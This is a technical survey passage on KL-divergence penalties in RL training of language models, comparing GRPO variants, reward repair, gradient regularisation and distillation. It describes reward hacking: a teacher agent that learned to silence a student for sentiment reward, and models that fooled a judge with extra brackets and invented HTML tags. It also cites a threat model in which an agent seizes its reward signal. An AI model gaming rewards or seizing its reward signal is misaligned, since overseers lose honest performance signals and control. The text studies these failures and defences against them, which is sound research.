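Suppose a trusted operator never opens a certain valve, and a clone of the operator's policy opens it once in a thousand times. KL(operator || clone) is then 0.001 nats, which is an excellent imitation. If a learner opens the valve one time in ten, KL(learner || clone) is only 0.37 nats, but KL(learner || operator) is infinite.

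Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that better imitation doesn't remove this gap. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which holds many hypotheses about how the person acts, weights each by its prior plausibility and its success at predicting past actions, and averages their predictions. The hypotheses that predicted well agree in familiar situations but may disagree in new ones, where the imitator has to give some probability to acts the person would never commit, because the person's past actions don't rule them out. A learner trained on reward can seek out those acts.

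The theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers all possible computer programs as hypotheses and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the person well can be modified to maximise reward once some event E happens. Both versions make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before then can't change their relative weights. The modified program has a lower weight only because it is longer.

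If the added rule takes 20 bits, its weight is lower by a factor of about a million. The total divergence from the imitator of a learner that obeys the rule after E is then at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, however long it acts.

In general, the limit on the divergence depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and the level of reward the learner aims for, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only means that the simplest events have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

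The result is alarming only if very high reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, since the surest way for a capable agent to earn maximum reward permanently may be to seize control of the reward signal. They don't attribute the problem to KL divergence in particular. A limit on total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because an agent optimised under it would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference were a perfect imitation. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

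### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether the argument matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

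A constant penalty weight didn't work because it was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues instead designed the network so that its total divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed a budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

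The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of the allowed divergence in the first few turns to establish the silence. Continuing it then added almost no divergence, because Mixtral itself predicts another empty turn after several in a row. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased the reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved in the same direction but couldn't switch to the new spacing or keep the student silent within the limit.

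Like the bicycle riding in circles, this behavior lets the learner collect a small reward over and over. Here the KL limit applied throughout, and most of the teacher's KL divergence came from starting the loop.

Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts, and it rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the same budget, the silence became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, even though the divergence per token was lower. They advise engineers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

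Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training text has a teacher who repeatedly gives a student empty replies, so the learner is probably further from the human writers than from Mixtral, which imitates them. Their doubt is a guess about the data. The experiment supports the theorem only in part, because Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator and the teacher's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It does show that a learner can push a predictive model into a simple pattern unlike human writing while incurring a single early KL penalty.

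Cohen and colleagues warn against an uncertain reference, while Rudner and colleagues wanted the reference to be uncertain in states without demonstrations. The difference comes from the reward. Rudner and colleagues rewarded their robot hand only for success, so freedom in unfamiliar states let it find better movements. Cohen and colleagues assume a faulty reward, which does the most damage in those states.

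### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three plausible hypotheses about a driver give braking a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and swerving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.8 and swerves with probability 0.05. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it asks a person what to do. If any plausible hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it.

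As long as the correct hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would. A learner therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. An ordinary Bayesian imitator doesn't provide this guarantee.

One drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and waits for a person. It asks for help less and less often, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited future, but there could be many early interruptions in a field with constant surprises. Another drawback is that limiting the agent to what a person might do gives up some of what a better-than-human agent could achieve.

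The largest obstacle is that, when Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to build such an imitator at a useful scale, so they had no experiment to report. Comparing several separately trained models would roughly approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where failure would be catastrophic, because the models might all overlook the same possibility.

### When no good reference exists

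All of these penalties assume a reference policy worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that many tasks lack one. If the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the learner's performance close to the reference's, and a weak penalty lets the learner exploit the proxy reward. Changing the type of divergence doesn't fix this, and there may be no penalty weight that avoids both problems.

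Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with the objection. It ensures that the learner does no worse than the reference, but it ensures near-optimal behaviour only if the reference is already near-optimal. The objection is weaker when the reward is correct, as it was for AlphaStar, which finished far above its reference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the objection in four of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used, leaving out the language model. Most of their reference policies were clones, two of which were trained on only a few demonstrations. They rearranged the gridworld to make it harder, and the reference policy there had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. They trained policies on the proxy reward with the best of the divergence penalties and compared the results with those of a method that repairs the proxy instead.

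The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the designer's reward:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects judgements on whether that policy's episodes or the reference policy's are better, and fits the correction to those judgements. Two extra loss terms keep the correction small where the proxy already ranks a pair of episodes correctly. Where the proxy ranks them incorrectly, the terms favour lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high.

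Policies trained on the repaired reward beat the reference in all four environments and outperformed policies trained with divergence penalties on the same weak references. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference was an untrained network with random weights. The reference only has to provide a useful contrast with the exploiting policy, so it needs far less skill than a reference that the learner must stay close to.

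A simulated annotator that knew the true reward made the judgements in these experiments, as in most of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari tests. People would be less consistent, particularly when comparing whole episodes of thousands of steps. Each result averages three runs. In glucose monitoring, training for much longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

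## Reasoning models and the choice to drop the KL penalty

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results by repairing a faulty reward than by penalising distance from a weak reference. In mathematics and programming, the reward often needs less repair, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. With a more trustworthy reward, several developers have dropped the KL penalty.

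### What a small penalty allows

Researchers call the checking program a verifier. It usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the reference solves a problem with probability p0, the best policy under a reward-term penalty solves it with probability

p = p0 × exp(1/beta) / ( 1 − p0 + p0 × exp(1/beta) )

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time (p0 = 0.1). With a KL weight, beta, of 1, the best policy solves it 23 per cent of the time, and with a beta of 0.1 it does so 99.96 per cent of the time. A model that always solves the problem, and keeps its correct solutions in the reference's proportions, diverges from the reference by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a beta of 0.001. At that weight, the penalty for 2.3 nats is about 0.002, compared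 with a reward of 1 for a correct solution.

In theory, then, a small penalty hardly limits accuracy on problems that the reference sometimes solves. It mainly affects which correct solutions the model writes. Real training differs because it stops before the optimum and most recipes for reasoning models put the penalty in the loss.

### How GRPO works

Many of these recipes build on GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each problem, the current model writes a group of answers and the verifier scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

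A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

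Training then maximises the average over tokens of

min( w × A, clip(w) × A ) − beta × ( u − ln u − 1 )

Here w is the token's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. The clip function keeps w within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The last bracket estimates the KL divergence from the reference, with u = pi0/pi for that token. Its average over tokens sampled from pi equals KL(pi || pi0), and unlike a plain log ratio, it is never negative. For four tokens with log(pi/pi0) of 0.69, 0, −0.69 and 2.08, the estimates are 0.19, 0, 0.31 and 1.20.

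### Limiting each update and limiting the total distance

Clipping also keeps a policy near another policy, but it compares the learner with its own most recent version. Once an update has raised the probability of a token in a good answer by 20 per cent, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further during that update. The next answers come from the updated policy, and the limit is then measured from that policy. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could reach about 0.9 in 50 updates without rising more than 20 per cent in any of them.

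The KL penalty measures distance from the original model, so it keeps growing as small policy updates add up. A recipe without the penalty still limits how fast the policy changes, but its objective doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the original model.

DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, removes the KL penalty. It also skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and raises the upper clipping limit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo as two more recipes without the penalty. According to the paper, developers dropped it so that models could move further from the base model, while Moonshot AI kept it in Kimi for stable training. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training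 and may not improve the result, which fits what Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards.

### Why the penalty moved into the loss

InstructGPT put the KL penalty in the reward. Huang and colleagues explain that reasoning recipes often put it in the loss instead, to avoid penalising long answers. A penalty in the reward sums the log ratios over an answer's tokens. If a model has drifted by 0.01 nats per token, the sum is 5 nats for a 500-token answer and 100 nats for a 10,000-token answer. With beta at 0.01, the penalty is 0.05 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, which cancels the whole reward for being correct. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so a longer answer doesn't get a larger penalty just for its length.

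Training shifts token probabilities slightly almost everywhere, and these shifts add up in the KL penalty over the long reasoning that models often need to solve hard problems. Length alone doesn't raise the penalty, because tokens whose probabilities match the reference policy's add nothing to it.

As the two-step example showed, the loss-term penalty ignores divergence that an action will cause later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, tried to account for this later divergence. Training collapsed on all three of their models when they used the obvious method, which is to subtract the penalty from the verifier's reward before GRPO normalises it.

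They attribute the collapse to the normalisation. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, ordinary GRPO makes no update. With the penalty in the reward, small differences in divergence give the answers slightly different rewards, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates those differences to the size of a normal advantage. The model then trains on them as strongly as it would on the difference between right and wrong answers. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, wherever the divergence occurred.

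Yao and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, normalisation also makes GRPO maximise 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of the pass rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the model succeeds on half its attempts and about 10 when it succeeds on one in a hundred. A fixed penalty weight therefore has about a fifth as much influence, relative to the reward, on the harder problem.

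Their method, FRPO, computes the advantage from the verifier's reward alone. For each token, it then subtracts beta times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the answer. In effect, this is a penalty added to the reward but left out of the normalisation. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that at least one of 16 answers is correct on two sets of competition problems. The models are versions of Qwen3, an open model family, and were trained on about 12,000 problems.

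| Training | AIME 2024, 1.7B | AIME 2024, 4B | AIME 2024, 30B | OlympiadBench, 1.7B | OlympiadBench, 4B | OlympiadBench, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.9 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 61.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.8 | 29.4 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 27.2 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| GRPO, penalty in the reward | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
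| FRPO | 27.0 | 41.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 77.7 |

GRPO's usual penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model a lot but lowered the largest model's score on all six benchmarks. This may help explain why developers disagree about the penalty. FRPO was clearly best on the largest model and about level with the usual penalty on the smaller ones. The published margins come from resampling answers, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. FRPO also brings back some pressure against long answers, because its sum runs to the end of the text.

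### Estimating the penalty and moving the reference

Even with the penalty in the loss, GRPO misestimates the divergence, because its estimate is correct only for tokens sampled from the current policy, and the answers in a batch come from a slightly older one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that each token's penalty should be multiplied by w, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. If the current policy is half as likely to pick a token as the older one was, that token's penalty should count half as much.

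RPG, a family of methods that includes this correction, was used to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. One version, which puts the learner first in the divergence, averaged 57 per cent on AIME 2024 after 400 steps and 51 per cent on AIME 2025. DAPO scored 54 and 45 per cent on the same two tests, and GRPO scored 38 and 34. The gap may not be due to the correction alone, because RPG also borrowed DAPO's problem selection and its penalty for overlong answers. The versions of RPG also differed widely, scoring from 45 to 59 per cent on AIME 2024.

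Zhang and colleagues also regularly replace RPG's reference with a recent copy of the learner, instead of keeping the original model. This saves memory, because they can store the copy's probabilities when it generates the answers and don't need to keep a second model loaded.

Replacing the reference policy with the current policy after each round of training makes the KL penalty work somewhat like clipping, because it limits the pace of training but not how far the policy eventually moves. If the first round reached the optimum pi0 × exp(r/beta), and that policy became the new reference, the second round would reach pi0 × exp(2r/beta), apart from the normalising constant. Ten such rounds with a penalty weight beta of 1 would produce the same policy as one round with beta at 0.1.

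The path the policy takes during training may still matter. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. With a fixed reference, the model's summaries beat the human-written ones 62 per cent of the time. With a reference that moved at regular intervals, they won 78 per cent of the time, and no value of beta with a fixed reference matched that.

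### Training past the peak

Training can go wrong even with a correct verifier. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 steps, then fell while the training reward kept rising. The model had settled on ways of solving the training problems that didn't carry over to new ones. It hadn't found a loophole in the reward, because the verifier applied the same test to the training and AIME problems.

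They returned to the best checkpoint and resumed training with a learner-first KL penalty in the loss. They used that checkpoint as the reference because a penalty towards the original base model quickly worsened performance. They measured accuracy over 32 answers to each problem.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy on AIME 2024 as training continued |
|---|---|
| None | Fell at once |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Fell later |
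| 1.0 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence explains part of this. Suppose the reference uses four methods equally often and the learner drops three of them. The learner-first divergence, KL(pi || pi0), is then only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, which lowers the return by 0.14 at a weight of 0.1. Such a small penalty barely discourages the learner from abandoning methods it may need for new problems. In the experiment, larger weights sharply reduced KL(pi || pi0), but KL(pi0 || pi) fell much more slowly.

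Like DQfD, which kept demonstrations in its replay memory, ARMOR adds to each group one correct answer written by the reference. It also replaces the learner's probabilities in the clipping ratio with a mixture of learner and reference. Suppose the mixture is 90 per cent learner and 10 per cent reference, and a token has a probability of 0.01 under the learner and 0.5 under the reference. Ordinary clipping at 20 per cent lets the learner's probability rise to 0.012 in one update, while clipping with the mixture lets it rise to 0.023.

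With ARMOR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved for another 200 steps. Its average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 45.6 to 54.3. Training with only the reference answers was stable but reached lower scores, while training with only the mixture raised the peak but didn't prevent the later fall. Huang and colleagues chose their checkpoints by AIME 2024 scores, which inflates the results on that benchmark, but scores on the other two also rose. The method did better when they periodically updated the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did.

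### A verifier that accepts some wrong answers

Verifiers also make mistakes, as a test suite may pass a program that fails on other inputs. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies such errors or only inherits them from the base model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly.

They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong.

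The closed-form optimum under a KL penalty keeps that 13 per cent at every beta, because right and wrong answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. Training without a penalty did better when each problem had its own wrong answer, with 2.5 per cent of accepted answers wrong and the network right 97 per cent of the time.

The improvement comes from using one network for all the problems. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "01" on one of 64 problems. On the other 63, "01" earns no reward, so training lowers its probability. Because the problems share weights, "01" becomes less likely on the faulty problem too. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

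Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 to the runs in which each problem had its own wrong answer returned the wrong share of accepted answers to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A model that always gave accepted answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy, would be right about 87 per cent of the time. The rest of the drop presumably comes from answers the verifier rejects, which training doesn't fully remove under a penalty that strong.

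The KL penalty preserved the reference policy's mistakes along with its skills. This is harmful when training would have corrected those mistakes, but it could help when training makes them worse. When all 64 problems shared a wrong answer, none of them lowered its probability. At a learning rate three times higher than in the main runs, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers rose by 60 percentage points.

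The experiment is a toy one, with two-token answers and wrong answers that the researchers planted during supervised training, and the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate. It still shows that an accurate formula for the optimum can poorly predict what training produces. It also suggests fixing verifier errors that many problems share before scattered ones. Removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing an equal number of scattered errors, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

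### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

Ackermann and colleagues try to prevent reward hacking without tying the model to a reference. They reason that many exploits are narrow spikes in the reward. A slight change in an answer, such as odd formatting, greatly raises the proxy score while the true quality stays the same. A policy sitting on such a spike is sensitive to small changes in its parameters, so they steer training towards flatter regions. Their objective is

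average proxy reward − gamma × (length of the policy gradient)²

where gamma is a weight, not a discount rate. To estimate the slope of the extra term, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again and take the difference. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in their tests, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to write the answers.

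They compared it with a KL penalty on three kinds of reward. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, a learned model gave the reward, and the score was how often another language model chose the answer over a reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, either a rule-based check or a small language model acting as judge gave the reward, and the score was true accuracy.

| Training | AlpacaFarm, learned reward, 3B | GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5B | GSM8K, rule-based check, 1.5B | GSM8K, language model judge, 0.5B | GSM8K, language model judge, 1.5B |
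|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, it prevented near-total failure in the larger model. This is the best evidence for treating the two kinds of reward differently, and it supports dropping the penalty only where a program can check the answer. The judge was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answer. Without a safeguard, the smaller model learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised its score from the judge but not its accuracy.

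Liu and colleagues had found that KL penalties didn't stop policies from over-optimising a language model judge. They used larger models and a different scale of scores, so the two results may differ because the penalty's effective strength differed.

Gradient regularisation performed best in every column, and it also helped where the reward had no loophole to exploit. On the harder MATH benchmark, a model trained without a safeguard kept improving on the easiest questions after 250 steps but got worse on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, the model improved on both. But the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, and the theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method might favour a broad, flat region of the reward that is wrong.

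None of these tests of the KL penalty measured whether it keeps a model's written reasoning readable to people. The brackets and tags are the nearest evidence, but they concern a judge's weakness more than the clarity of the reasoning. A learner-first KL penalty should discourage such strings, but it has little effect at a weight as small as R1's.

### Teachers return as on-policy distillation

While some developers dropped the penalty for moving away from an old model, others began to train language models mainly by pulling them towards a better one. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token. Training lowers the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities at each token. This is close to kickstarting, in which a game-playing student learned from a teacher in the states the student itself reached,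 but the language-model version usually puts the student's distribution first in the divergence and can work without a reward. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole answer.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Nicolicioiu and colleagues mainly studied the version that collapsed in their toy problem, where that information is one of the student's own correct answers. Their formula for its optimal policy is

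pi*(y) ∝ pi0(y) × exp( (average of ln[ pi0(y | demonstration) / pi0(y) ]) / (1 + beta) )

Suppose the base model writes one correct solution three times as often as another. On average, seeing a demonstration makes the common solution four times as likely and the rare one twice as likely, because most demonstrations resemble the common solution. The ratio of their probabilities then grows from 3 to 6 with no KL penalty, and to 4.2 with beta at 1. Under GRPO's reward and a KL penalty, the ratio would stay at 3, since both solutions are correct.

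They then tested the method on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right.

| Model and training | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
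| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

In a second test, a small model had to find routes through networks of named things, such as chains of birds or fruits. The training networks had both short and long routes. The self-distilled model learned the short ones and did well on similar networks, but it failed completely on networks with broken links, which required the long ones. Demonstrations from a more varied outside model didn't fix this, and neither did the KL penalty towards the reference policy, which all the methods in this test used.

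Token entropy, a common measure of variety that averages the model's uncertainty about the next token, would have missed the problem. It was higher for self-distillation than for GRPO on the science questions, even though self-distillation solved fewer of them with 16 answers per question. Self-distillation was slightly better on one model and clearly better on the other when only a single answer was wanted, but GRPO was better on both when many answers could be drawn and checked with a verifier. These results may not extend to teachers that see other information, such as the error message from a failed program, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not study.
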